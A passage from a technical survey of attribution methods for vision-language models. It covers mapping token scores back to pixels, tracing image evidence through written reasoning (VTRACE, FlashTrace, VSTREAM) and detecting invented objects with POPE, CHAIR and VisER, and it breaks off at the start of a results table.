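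Suppose a 1,344 by 896 photograph fills three columns and two rows of tiles. A token in column $c$ and row $r$ of a tile starts $28c$ pixels to the right of the tile's top-left corner and $28r$ pixels below it. In the thumbnail, the photograph's width is reduced by a factor of 3 and its height by a factor of 2, so each thumbnail token covers 84 by 56 pixels of the photograph, the same area as six tile tokens.

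This difference in size matters when combining the scores. If a thumbnail token receives 0.012 of the attention and the six tile tokens over the same area receive 0.001 each, the thumbnail accounts for two thirds of the region's total of 0.018. Assigning each token's full score to every pixel it covers and adding the results gives 0.013 per pixel, with 92% from the thumbnail. Dividing the thumbnail's score by six first gives 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003 per pixel, with two thirds from the thumbnail. Logit-lens scores aren't shares of a total, so averaging the thumbnail and tile maps makes more sense for them.

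It is often better to show the thumbnail and tile maps separately, because the model uses the two views differently. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* replaced an object's tokens in the thumbnail, the tiles, or both with an average token. Before any replacement, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy was 72.6% for drawing a box around the object and 83.3% for naming it. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each replacement.

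| Object tokens replaced in | Drawing a box | Naming the object |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail only | 36.4 | 9.5 |
| Tiles only | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Both | 61.4 | 50.1 |

The model evidently gets most of its information about location from the thumbnail. For naming, the two views look redundant, although the study describes them as complementary. Removing either view alone lowers the score by less than 10 points, while removing both lowers it by 50, the same pattern as in the photograph with two dogs. A test that removes a region's tokens from only one view will therefore greatly underestimate how much the answer depends on that region.

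### Tokens without a grid

BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and the first Qwen-VL connect the encoder to the language model with a resampler, called a Q-Former in the first two. The resampler has a fixed number of learned query vectors, and each draws on the whole image through cross-attention, which is attention from one set of vectors to another. The outputs are the visual tokens, so a token doesn't correspond to a particular image patch.

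Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, pass the scores through the resampler's own attention weights. If $a_i$ is the attention from the start of the answer to visual token $i$, and $B_{ij}$ is the attention from that token to image patch $j$, the patch's score is

$$A_j = \sum_i a_i B_{ij}.$$

For example, the answer might give one token a weight of 0.06 and another 0.02. The first token places 0.10 of its attention on a dog patch and 0.05 on a sofa patch, and the second places 0.01 and 0.20 on the same patches. The dog patch scores 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0062, and the sofa patch scores 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0070. The sofa patch scores higher even though the token with the larger weight attends more to the dog patch. For LLaVA-1.5, $B$ is the identity matrix, so the formula returns the ordinary map.

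Zhang and colleagues average attention over the heads but keep every pair of layers separate, which gives 144 maps for BLIP-2 (24 language-model layers times 6 cross-attention layers). They then divide each map by the one for the instruction "Write a general description of the image." to remove attention that doesn't depend on the question. On TextVQA, the box containing the answer received more of this relative attention than an average box of the same size, in most layers of all four models tested. Mapping attention through the resampler therefore preserves useful information about location.

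The product has the same weakness as attention rollout, since it ignores what the value vectors contain. In a Q-Former, the queries also exchange information, so a token may contain information from another query. The first Qwen-VL avoids this mixing because it has a single cross-attention layer.

Models with several encoders need one map per encoder. In the comparisons in *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026), the DINOv3 encoder has a 14 by 14 grid and SigLIP has a 24 by 24 grid, so a DINOv3 cell covers almost three times the area of a SigLIP cell. The maps have to be enlarged to a common size before they can be compared or added. If the model fuses the encoders before the language model, attention to the fused tokens doesn't show how much each encoder contributed. According to the paper, its attention maps are different from the weights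 that combine the encoders.

### Does a token describe its own patch?

All these corrections assign each token's score to its position in the image. But the encoder mixes information between patches, so a token may represent content from elsewhere in the image.

The assumption holds fairly well for named objects. The next table shows accuracy in naming an object after *Mechanisms of Object Localization* replaced different sets of visual tokens. The interior is the object without its outermost ring of tokens. Outliers are tokens whose norm is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

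| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 83.3% |
| Object's interior | 55.3% | 81.9% |
| Whole object | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| Random 8% of the image | 56.6% | 83.1% |
| Outliers | 59.5% | 83.4% |

The study selected its images much as Neo and colleagues did, so it can't show how often a model needs the object. It does show that most of the usable information stays at the object's tokens, though not at the exact patch, because the outer ring is nearly enough without the interior. A map that is bright only on a dog's outline may therefore be as accurate as one bright in the middle.

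The assumption is much weaker for some background tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large image encoders produce a few patch tokens with norms about ten times the usual size. These tokens appeared at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background, and made up 2.4% of tokens in the encoder DINOv2.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to read information from single tokens. The models identified a token's exact position 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens, compared with 22.8% from high-norm tokens. Reconstructions of the patch's pixels were also worse from high-norm tokens. However, high-norm tokens held more information about the whole image. From one high-norm token, a model could identify an aircraft's type in 79.1% of photographs, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. They conclude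 that the encoder reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) qualifies this conclusion, because it found that such tokens relate more to structure and texture than to high-level concepts.

A bright cell on empty sky may therefore have little to do with the sky. Darcet and colleagues train the encoder with extra tokens, called registers, that take over the storage. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, achieve a similar effect without training. They identify the few neurons that create the high norms, copy those neurons' strongest activation into one added token and set the neurons to zero at all other tokens. In the examples shown for LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, this edit removed the bright spots at high-norm patches from the language model's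 attention map. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, although the language model never received the added token. Neo and colleagues' replacement tests also suggest that assistants hardly need high-norm tokens to name objects. When they replaced the highest-norm tokens, about three per image, LLaVA-1.5 dropped the object from only 5% of its descriptions.

Whether these tokens stand out in an attention map seems to depend on the model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that they receive about seven times as much attention from the language model as other visual tokens, while *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely disregards them. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compared InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share an encoder but have different language models. Attention sinks received 2% of the attention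 within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, so the encoder alone doesn't determine how much attention they receive.

### Restoring one token at a time

A stronger challenge comes from Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, who applied causal tracing to image encoders. They began with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They recorded the score $s$ for the original image and for a copy corrupted with random noise. Then they ran the corrupted copy again with the state of one token in one layer replaced by its state from the original run. The token's causal contribution is the share of the lost score that this restores:

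$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the score falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one token raises it to 0.25, then $\Gamma$ is 0.5.

They compared $\Gamma$ with the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the described object. Across 100 examples, the correlation was 0.062. They then applied the procedure to larger models, using diffusion-based corruption and blur.

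| Model | Correlation, diffusion | Correlation, blur |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| SmolVLM | 0.001 | −0.002 |

In LLaVA-1.5, the largest contribution averaged 0.95 with diffusion and 0.64 with blur, so a lack of influential tokens does not explain the low correlations. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can have a strong effect without lying on the object. In CLIP, several of the most influential tokens were completely outside the box.

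However, the overlap measure exaggerates the mismatch. It is intersection over union, the area shared by the patch and the box divided by the total area they cover, so a patch wholly inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 1/20 = 0.05. One of the paper's main examples is a token with a contribution of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, whose patch could easily be in the middle of the object. If the correlations pool different images, differences in box size also distort them, because a patch wholly inside its box scores lower when the box is larger. The share of the patch inside the box would be a better measure.

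$\Gamma$ is also unstable when the corruption barely changes the score, because the denominator is close to zero. The paper doesn't specify which output replaces the image–text score in the larger models, so it is unclear what those models' tokens contributed to.

*Where To Look?* conflicts less with the replacement experiments than it seems to. Those experiments changed all of an object's tokens after the encoder had finished and checked whether the model still named the object. Causal tracing restores a single token partway through the encoder, and later layers can spread its content to any other token. A high-norm background token that stores information about the whole image could therefore restore much of the score by itself. *Where To Look?* gives good reason to distrust a single bright cell in the background, but it is weak evidence that maps of named objects generally highlight the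 wrong place.

### Charts

Token scores are harder to map back to pixels in charts, because an answer can depend on a thin line or a small number on an axis. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) aggregates the language model's attention to the visual tokens over all heads and layers, then maps it back to the encoder's patch grid. This gives a map for every word of the answer without using gradients. An earlier chart study, *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient and sums the results across layers.

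Hutchinson and colleagues tested their maps by deletion and report that the results support the maps' faithfulness. The test is useful because averaged attention often includes sinks, and high-norm tokens are likely to occur in a chart's large blank areas. But deleting whole cells can't confirm any detail finer than a cell. If a 12-pixel axis label shares a 28-pixel token with the end of a bar, the map can't separate them. The fill used for deleted cells also matters, since a grey rectangle in a bar chart can look like another bar.

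### When to work in pixels

Changing the photograph and measuring the effect on the answer avoids all the inverse steps, because the software crops, tiles and merges the changed image as usual. The encoder's mixing doesn't distort the result either. Working in pixels is therefore safer for models with tiles, resamplers or several encoders. AnswerMap's bands work this way, and Liang and colleagues' averaging of several views is a partial alternative for logit-lens maps.

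Xing and colleagues made the cropping step of tiled models differentiable so that they could optimize a mask that goes through the same cuts as the image. On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, their method's insertion area was only 0.006 higher than that of the best competing method. On LLaVA-OneVision, which uses several resolutions, it was 0.778, compared with 0.551 for the same competitor. The models differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that methods tied to the internal layout lose accuracy as the layout gets more complicated.

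Token scores still help show what the language model uses from the encoder's output, and they usually take much less computation. A simple way to check their placement is to change one small square of the photograph, run only the encoder and projector, and see which visual tokens change most. These should be the tokens that the mapping assigns to that square. Changes in other tokens show how far the encoder has spread the square's content.

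## Tracing image evidence through written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, a model shown a photograph of a police officer and asked about the person's job might first write that the person is wearing a cap with a badge, then answer "police officer". By that point, the written reasoning nearly determines the answer. An attribution map for the answer alone can therefore fail to highlight the cap, even though the cap led the model to write about a badge.

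*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how extended reasoning affects attribution in a text-only model. Qwen3-8B had to find facts scattered through a long document, and its correct answers were attributed using AttnLRP. With extended reasoning, the reasoning's share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of key input tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the input by attribution fell from 26% to below 10%.

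The effect is even stronger for images. *Tracing the Evidence* found that the image accounted for only 0.7% of the direct contributions to an answer from Qwen3-VL-8B. Lv and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image falls steadily as it reasons, which leaves little for a direct map to show by the end.

### Direct, best and all paths

Suppose the officer's cap contributes 0.05 to the answer directly, 0.4 to the word "wearing" and 0.3 to the word "badge". "Wearing" contributes 0.5 to the answer and "badge" contributes 0.4. These weights are invented and use a scale where the largest contribution in the sequence is 1. The strength of a path is the product of its weights, and the cap's total contribution to the answer is the sum of its path strengths. The table also includes two other patches.

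| Patch | Direct | Through "wearing" | Through "badge" | Best path | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Jacket | 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Which patch ranks highest depends on which paths are counted. The wall ranks highest by direct attribution, the jacket by the best path, and the cap by the sum of all paths, since its evidence reaches the answer along several of them.

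*Tracing the Evidence* gives a real example with an officer's cap and the same two words. Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

### How VTRACE adds up the paths

The method in *Tracing the Evidence*, from September 2026, is called VTRACE. It begins by estimating how much each token contributes directly to every later one. In each layer, attention adds an update $\Delta_j$ to the state at position $j$. Head $h$ builds its part of the update from vectors $f_i^h$, one for each earlier token $i$, weighted by the attention $\alpha_{ji}^h$. VTRACE subtracts from each input token's vector the average for its modality, meaning all image tokens or all prompt words:

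$$\tilde f_i^{h} = f_i^{h} - \frac{1}{|M(i)|}\sum_{r \in M(i)} f_r^{h}.$$

This centring removes whatever all image tokens have in common, so that a patch gets credit only for what sets it apart. The direct contribution then measures how far the centred vector points in the direction of the update, averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\left(\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{\ell,h}\; \tilde f_i^{\ell,h} \cdot \Delta_j^{\ell}\right)^+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{\ell} \rVert}.$$

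VTRACE divides the matrix $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat W$. The entries of $\hat W$ hold the one-step paths, those of $\hat W^2$ the summed two-step paths, and so on. For a sequence of $N$ tokens, the sum over every path length is

$$R = \sum_{\tau=1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\tau}\hat W^{\tau} = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - \mathbf{I},$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ sets how much long paths count. The sum stops at $N-1$ because contributions only run forward, so no path can have more steps than that. One matrix inversion therefore replaces a search through an enormous number of paths. With $\gamma = 1$, which worked best, the cap's entry for the answer is 0.37. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it would be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.105.

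The score of token $r$ for a set of target positions $\mathcal{A}$ also takes into account what the token received from earlier ones:

$$u_r = \Big(1 + \sum_{i<r} R_{ir}\Big) \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} R_{rj}.$$

If the cap had received 0.5 in total from earlier tokens, its score would be 1.5 × 0.37 = 0.555. This factor may favour patches low in the image, since they come later in reading order and can receive from more earlier tokens.

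Averaging over layers also discards their order. A path can combine the cap's contribution to "badge" in layer 30 with the contribution of "badge" to the answer in layer 5, even though layer 5 reads a state that cannot contain anything from layer 30. The paths are best understood as a scoring rule that needs to be validated by deletion tests.

### Ranking patches and words together

A user may want to know whether the answer depended more on the cap in the image or on a word in the question. Raw scores are a poor guide to this. When Qwen3-VL-8B correctly counted two dogs in a picture, neither of two earlier methods ranked an image patch among its top ten tokens. Option letters, punctuation and question words took up much of the ranking.

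VTRACE sets the balance by experiment. It replaces the image tokens, the prompt's words, or both with padding, and measures each time how far the log-probability of the model's response falls. If these falls are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, a Shapley split between two players gives

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I).$$

It then multiplies every image score by

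$$\lambda = \frac{\phi_I}{\phi_T} \cdot \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} u_r}{\sum_{\text{image}} u_r},$$

which makes the totals for image and text match the ratio $\phi_I : \phi_T$. For example, falls of 2 for the image, 5 for the text and 9 for both give $\phi_I = 3$ and $\phi_T = 6$. If the raw scores add up to 1 for the image and 10 for the text, $\lambda$ is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the image ends up with a third of the total. The order of the patches among themselves stays the same. In the picture with two dogs, seven of VTRACE's ten highest-ranked tokens were image patches.

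The split covers the whole response, even if the user asks only about the final answer. If the response describes the scene at length, the image could receive a large share even though the last step relied mainly on the question.

### Results on six benchmarks

*Tracing the Evidence* tested VTRACE against seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions, including MMStar, MathVista and VisualPuzzles. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote one response to each question, and every method explained that same response. The next table gives areas under the insertion and deletion curves, averaged over the six sets. The joint columns show results when image patches and question words are ranked and removed together.

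| Method | Image, insertion (higher is better) | Image, deletion (lower is better) | Joint, insertion | Joint, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| Information flow routes | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

The other three methods (ReAGent, HETA and FlowTracer) did worse than FlashTrace in every column. VTRACE did best on all six sets with this model and in most tests on three other models, with a few narrow losses.

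These results cover the whole response, most of which is reasoning, so they are good evidence that VTRACE finds the patches behind the response as a whole but weaker evidence that it finds those behind the final answer.

The sum over paths accounts for most of the improvement. Using only direct contributions lowered the insertion area from 0.631 to 0.578 for images and from 0.610 to 0.470 for images and text together. Leaving out the centring or the image–text scaling changed each area by at most 0.013. Adding the path sum to information flow routes improved that method too, so the benefit doesn't depend on VTRACE's weights.

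Including longer paths also shifts credit back towards the input. The image's share of the answer's credit rose from 0.7% to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. Direct contributions put 58% of a generated token's credit on the 20 tokens just before it, but with all paths included, 75% went to tokens further back.

VTRACE explains long responses efficiently because it uses the same matrix for every target. It took a median of 0.24 seconds to explain a single span and 0.26 seconds to explain all generated tokens. At around 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP.

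VTRACE's reliance on the written reasoning is also a weakness. *Tracing the Evidence* blurred each patch separately in four photographs and checked how much of the measured effect fell within each method's top 20% of patches. VTRACE led on two photographs, scoring 0.50 and 0.42 against the best competitor's 0.46 and 0.35, and tied on another. On a picture of a snooker player, it did slightly worse than AttnLRP because it also marked the player and the edge of the table. *Tracing the Evidence* suggests that VTRACE can miss regions that the reasoning doesn't clearly mention.

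### Information flow routes and FlashTrace

Both of these methods come from research on text models. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat a state $y$ as a sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and score each vector by how close it comes to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big).$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. For example, if the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1) add up to (4, 2), their proximities are 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 4 = 2, so they get two thirds and one third of the credit. The algorithm traces the connections backward from the predicted word and keeps those above a threshold. It needs only one run of the model. On one standard task it took 5 seconds, while a method based on repeated interventions took 8 minutes.

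A threshold helps make a readable diagram of the main routes, but it works badly when the evidence is spread over many weak routes. *Tracing the Evidence* uses the method to measure direct contributions, and by this measure the image received only 1.0% of the credit for the answer.

FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues' method, uses the same proximity score but can explain a whole span $S$ at once. A source token's vector $v_j$ is the same for every position that attends to it, so its total contribution through one head is

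$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}.$$

Adding the attention weights first means converting each source token only once, however long the span is. Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods.

FlashTrace traces through the reasoning in hops. It first attributes the answer, then uses the scores of the reasoning words as weights for a new target and attributes that. In the simplified example, the first hop gives the cap's direct contribution of 0.05 and the second adds 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32, so FlashTrace would also reach 0.37. The methods differ on longer paths. If "wearing" also contributed 0.2 to "badge", the path from the cap through both words would add 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.032. FlashTrace would need a third hop to find this contribution, while VTRACE includes it automatically.

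Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, follow only two-step paths. In every layer and head, they multiply the attention from the reasoning to the image by the attention from the answer to the reasoning. They ignore more complicated routes, citing earlier findings that indirect contributions are minor. VTRACE's ablation suggests that these contributions are not minor when the reasoning is long. In Gong and colleagues' own deletion tests, their maps did about as well as AttnLRP's or better, but the tests used datasets such as COCO captions, which offer little reasoning to trace.

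VTRACE, FlashTrace and information flow routes all set negative contributions to zero, so they can't show when a reasoning step counted against the answer. *DeltaTrace* (2026) proposes signed attribution for reasoning language models, which would identify such steps.

### Maps while the model is still writing

A user watching a model work through a geometry problem may want to see which part of the diagram each step relies on. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang and colleagues present VSTREAM, which produces an attribution map for each reasoning step as soon as the model finishes writing that step.

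The quantity they want is the fall in the log-probability of a step's words when the model cannot attend to a region. Measuring it takes one run of the model per region, so they train a small estimator to predict it from attention. They first group the visual tokens into 16 to 128 regions with similar content. For step $S$ and region $k$, the prediction is

$$\hat\Delta_k(S) = \sum_{\ell, h} w_{\ell,h}\, \bar A^{\ell,h}_{S,k},$$

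where $\bar A^{\ell,h}_{S,k}$ is the average attention from the step's words to the region in one head. With equal weights $w_{\ell,h}$, this would be the plain attention average. VSTREAM instead learns one weight per head, about a thousand in total, from 2,000 examples. For each example, Kang and colleagues block 32 random sets of regions and adjust the weights to make the predictions correlate with the measured effects. This takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

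The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task. The rank correlation compares predicted with measured effects, and the next column shows how much the log-probability falls after blocking the five highest-ranked regions.

| Method | Rank correlation | Fall in log-probability | Time per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 s |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 s |
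| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 s |
| Token Activation Map | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 s |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 s |

VSTREAM is about as accurate as the best slower methods and roughly 80 to 110 times as fast. Results on three other models were similar. VSTREAM also improves on average attention, which fits the earlier evidence that attention contains useful information that equal weighting obscures.

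The rows for random scores and Token Activation Map need caution. Random scores should have a correlation near zero. The 0.31 probably comes from adding up token scores within each region, which favours large regions, and these naturally matter more. The appendix describes Token Activation Map as attention multiplied by the length of the value vector, which differs from Li and colleagues' published method.

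When Kang and colleagues trained the estimator on one kind of task and tested it on another, the correlation dropped from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65, although training on a mixture of tasks avoided the drop. Each model also needs its own estimator. Because the formula scores every region separately, it can't represent redundant evidence, such as two dogs in an image when either one alone would be enough to support the answer.

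The estimator learns only from responses with correct answers, and its predictions get worse about a fifth of the way through incorrect reasoning. The maps of successful reasoning changed less from step to step, covering half the distance of those of unsuccessful reasoning (0.003 against 0.006 in a simplified map space). Kang and colleagues interpret this difference as a failing model switching between hypotheses, but some of it could come from noisier estimates for incorrect reasoning.

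A VSTREAM map shows which parts of the image support the current reasoning step, so it is rightly faint when the step is pure algebra. VTRACE's paths are meant to estimate which steps the final answer relied on, which a VSTREAM map doesn't show.

### Would the model have reasoned differently?

All of these tests use teacher forcing, so the word "badge" stays in the reasoning even when a researcher covers the officer's cap. The tests can detect that the states at the reasoning words lost information about the cap, but not that the model would have written something else if it had not seen the cap.

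For reasoning $r$ and answer $a$, the full probability is

$$p(a \mid I, Q) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid I, Q)\; p(a \mid I, Q, r).$$

Suppose the model mentions a badge 90% of the time when the cap is visible and 20% of the time when it is covered. After mentioning a badge, it answers "police officer" with probability 0.95 if the cap is visible and 0.90 if it is covered. If it doesn't mention a badge, the probability is 0.1 in both cases. With the reasoning fixed to text that mentions a badge, covering the cap lowers the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.90. When the model writes new reasoning, the probability falls from 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865 to 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

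*Tracing the Evidence* scores the whole response, which partly helps because the sentence about the badge becomes less likely when the cap disappears. But this score also drops when the model would only have changed its wording, as with the frisbee caption.

The direct test is to remove the region, let the model reason again several times, and count how often the answer changes. Comparing this count with the count from repeated runs on the original photograph would separate the effect of the region from ordinary variation between runs. Neither *Tracing the Evidence* nor Kang and colleagues use this test to evaluate their maps. It takes far more compute than scoring a fixed text, since each run can take thousands of tokens, but a researcher could use it only on the few regions that rank highest on a map that takes less compute to produce.

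## Image evidence and language priors behind invented objects

Object hallucination is the error of naming or affirming an object that is not in the image. The invented word must have come from the text, from something the model detected in the image, or from both. Attribution can help distinguish these sources, but a single heat map is rarely enough.

### How researchers count invented objects

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a microwave in the image?", half of them about absent objects. The random split uses any absent object, the popular split uses common ones, and the adversarial split uses objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* reports baseline accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B of 83.5% on the random split, 80.0% on the popular split and 76.0% on the adversarial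 split. The model evidently makes more mistakes about objects that would fit the scene.

CHAIR checks captions instead. It compares the objects a caption mentions with the photograph's annotations and computes two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

If one caption names a dog, a sofa and a cup that isn't there, and another correctly names a bed and a cat, then CHAIR$_I$ is 1/5 = 20% and CHAIR$_S$ is 1/2 = 50%. CHAIR recognizes only a fixed list of object categories, and a model can lower both rates by mentioning fewer objects. The rates also depend on experimental settings. For LLaVA-1.5-7B without correction, *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports a CHAIR$_I$ of 20.4%, while the relevance-propagation study reports 15.8%, so comparisons are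 informative mainly within a single study.

### Three causes and their maps

A model's caption for a photograph of a kitchen might mention a microwave that isn't there. The earlier text alone may have made the word likely, because the caption had already listed a sink and a refrigerator. The model may have mistaken a dark cabinet for a microwave. Or it may have recognized an oven correctly and added a microwave because the two often occur together. The table shows the evidence each cause should produce.

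| Cause | Brightest region | Effect of removing that region | Logit lens at that region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text made the word likely | Arbitrary | Almost none | Whatever is there |
| Misread cabinet | Cabinet | "Microwave" becomes unlikely | "Microwave" or something similar |
| Oven suggested a companion | Oven | "Microwave" becomes less likely | "Oven" |

A rescaled heat map can't show that a model named an absent object because of language priors alone, but removing the highlighted region can. Removal doesn't show whether the model mistook a cabinet for the object or recognized an oven and inferred that the object was nearby, since removing either the cabinet or the oven lowers the word's probability. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the model encoded at that region.

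Image evidence and language priors can also combine. The oven in the image may have led the model to write "kitchen", which may then have made "microwave" likely. When teacher forcing holds the caption fixed, the oven's influence through "kitchen" appears to come from the text, although it began in the image.

### Comparing the image with no image

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate the two kinds of support in *VisER* (2026). For an object word $o$, an image $I$, a prompt $x$ and the earlier words $y$,

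$$\log p(o \mid I, x, y) = \log p(o \mid x, y) + \log \frac{p(I \mid o, x, y)}{p(I \mid x, y)}.$$

The first term on the right is the support from the text. The second is what the image adds, which is the word's log-probability with the image minus its log-probability without it. Xing and colleagues use nearly the same log-likelihood ratio to select words, but they blur the image instead of leaving it out.

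If "microwave" has a probability of 0.6 with the photograph and 0.5 without it, the image adds only 0.18 nats to the word's log-probability. If the photograph raises the probability of "oven" from 0.06 to 0.6, the image adds 2.30 nats. But a large increase doesn't prove that the object is present. When the caption has not yet mentioned a kitchen, a photograph of a kitchen makes "microwave" more likely even if no microwave is in it.

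EAGLE's influence score helps show whether a word came from the image or from the text, but it also can't show whether the word is correct. As regions of the image are restored, the score adds up how far the word's probability is above its lowest value at each step. If a model mistakes a cabinet for a microwave and the cabinet is restored first, the probability of "microwave" might start at 0.8 and fall to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 as the surroundings appear. The score would then be 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8, and a correctly identified oven could easily get the same score.

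Chen and colleagues argue that their map remains valid even for words driven by a language prior, since the influence score can reveal the prior afterwards. This is reasonable when the map explains a whole sentence, because a word whose score does not change adds only a constant. But when such a word is the only target, all regions are equally unimportant and their order is arbitrary. Readers should therefore check the influence score before interpreting the map.

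### VisER's two scores

VisER replaces the comparison of probabilities with two scores computed from the model's states, so it needs no extra run without the image. Its first score, Visual Evidence, uses the logit lens. If $p_i(o)$ is the probability of the object word at visual token $i$, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{VE}(o) = \mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{ctx}}, h_o)\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\sum_i p_i(o)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

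Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $h_o$ is the state at the object word, and $h_{\text{ctx}}$ is the state at the end of the prompt, which includes information from the image. The constant $\tau$ is the average total evidence on a separate set of examples. The similarity measures how well the object fits the context, and the factor $\sigma$ lowers the score if few patches favour the word.

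The second score, Visual Reliance, compares similarity to the image with similarity to the earlier words:

$$\text{VR}(o) = \frac{S_{\text{img}}}{S_{\text{img}} + S_{\text{text}}}, \qquad S_{\text{img}} = \sum_i \frac{p_i(o)}{\sum_j p_j(o)}\, \mathrm{sim}^{+}(h_i, h_o).$$

$S_{\text{text}}$ is the average similarity between the object word's input vector and those of the most similar earlier words in the answer. $\mathrm{sim}^{+}$ is cosine similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The final score is $\alpha\,\text{VE} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{VR}$, and a low score indicates an invented object.

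For example, a real sink and an invented toothbrush might both have a similarity of 0.6 to a bathroom context. If the sink's total evidence is three times $\tau$, its VE is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If the toothbrush's total evidence is half of $\tau$, its VE is 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.37. If the sink has $S_{\text{img}}$ = 0.8 and $S_{\text{text}}$ = 0.6, its VR is 0.57. If the toothbrush has $S_{\text{img}}$ = 0.6 and $S_{\text{text}}$ = 0.9, its VR is 0.40. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, the combined score is 0.57 for the sink and 0.39 for the toothbrush.

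Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use two invented objects to show why they use both scores. A toothbrush in a bathroom fits the scene but has low VR. In a skateboarding photograph, poles and body movement give "ski" a high VR, but its VE is low because little in the image specifically favours skis.

The formulas are less strict than their names suggest. The total evidence can't be negative, so $\sigma$ is never below 0.5, and an answer with no evidence still gets half the VE it would get with unlimited evidence. In $S_{\text{img}}$, the weights sum to one, so the amount of evidence cancels out. An image in which every patch gives "toothbrush" a tiny probability can score as high as one with a clearly visible toothbrush. VR is therefore best understood as a comparison of similarities, not as the share of the probability that came from the image.

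The method still detects invented objects well. The next table shows how well it ranks real objects above invented ones in captions of COCO photographs (AUROC, where 50 is chance level).

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
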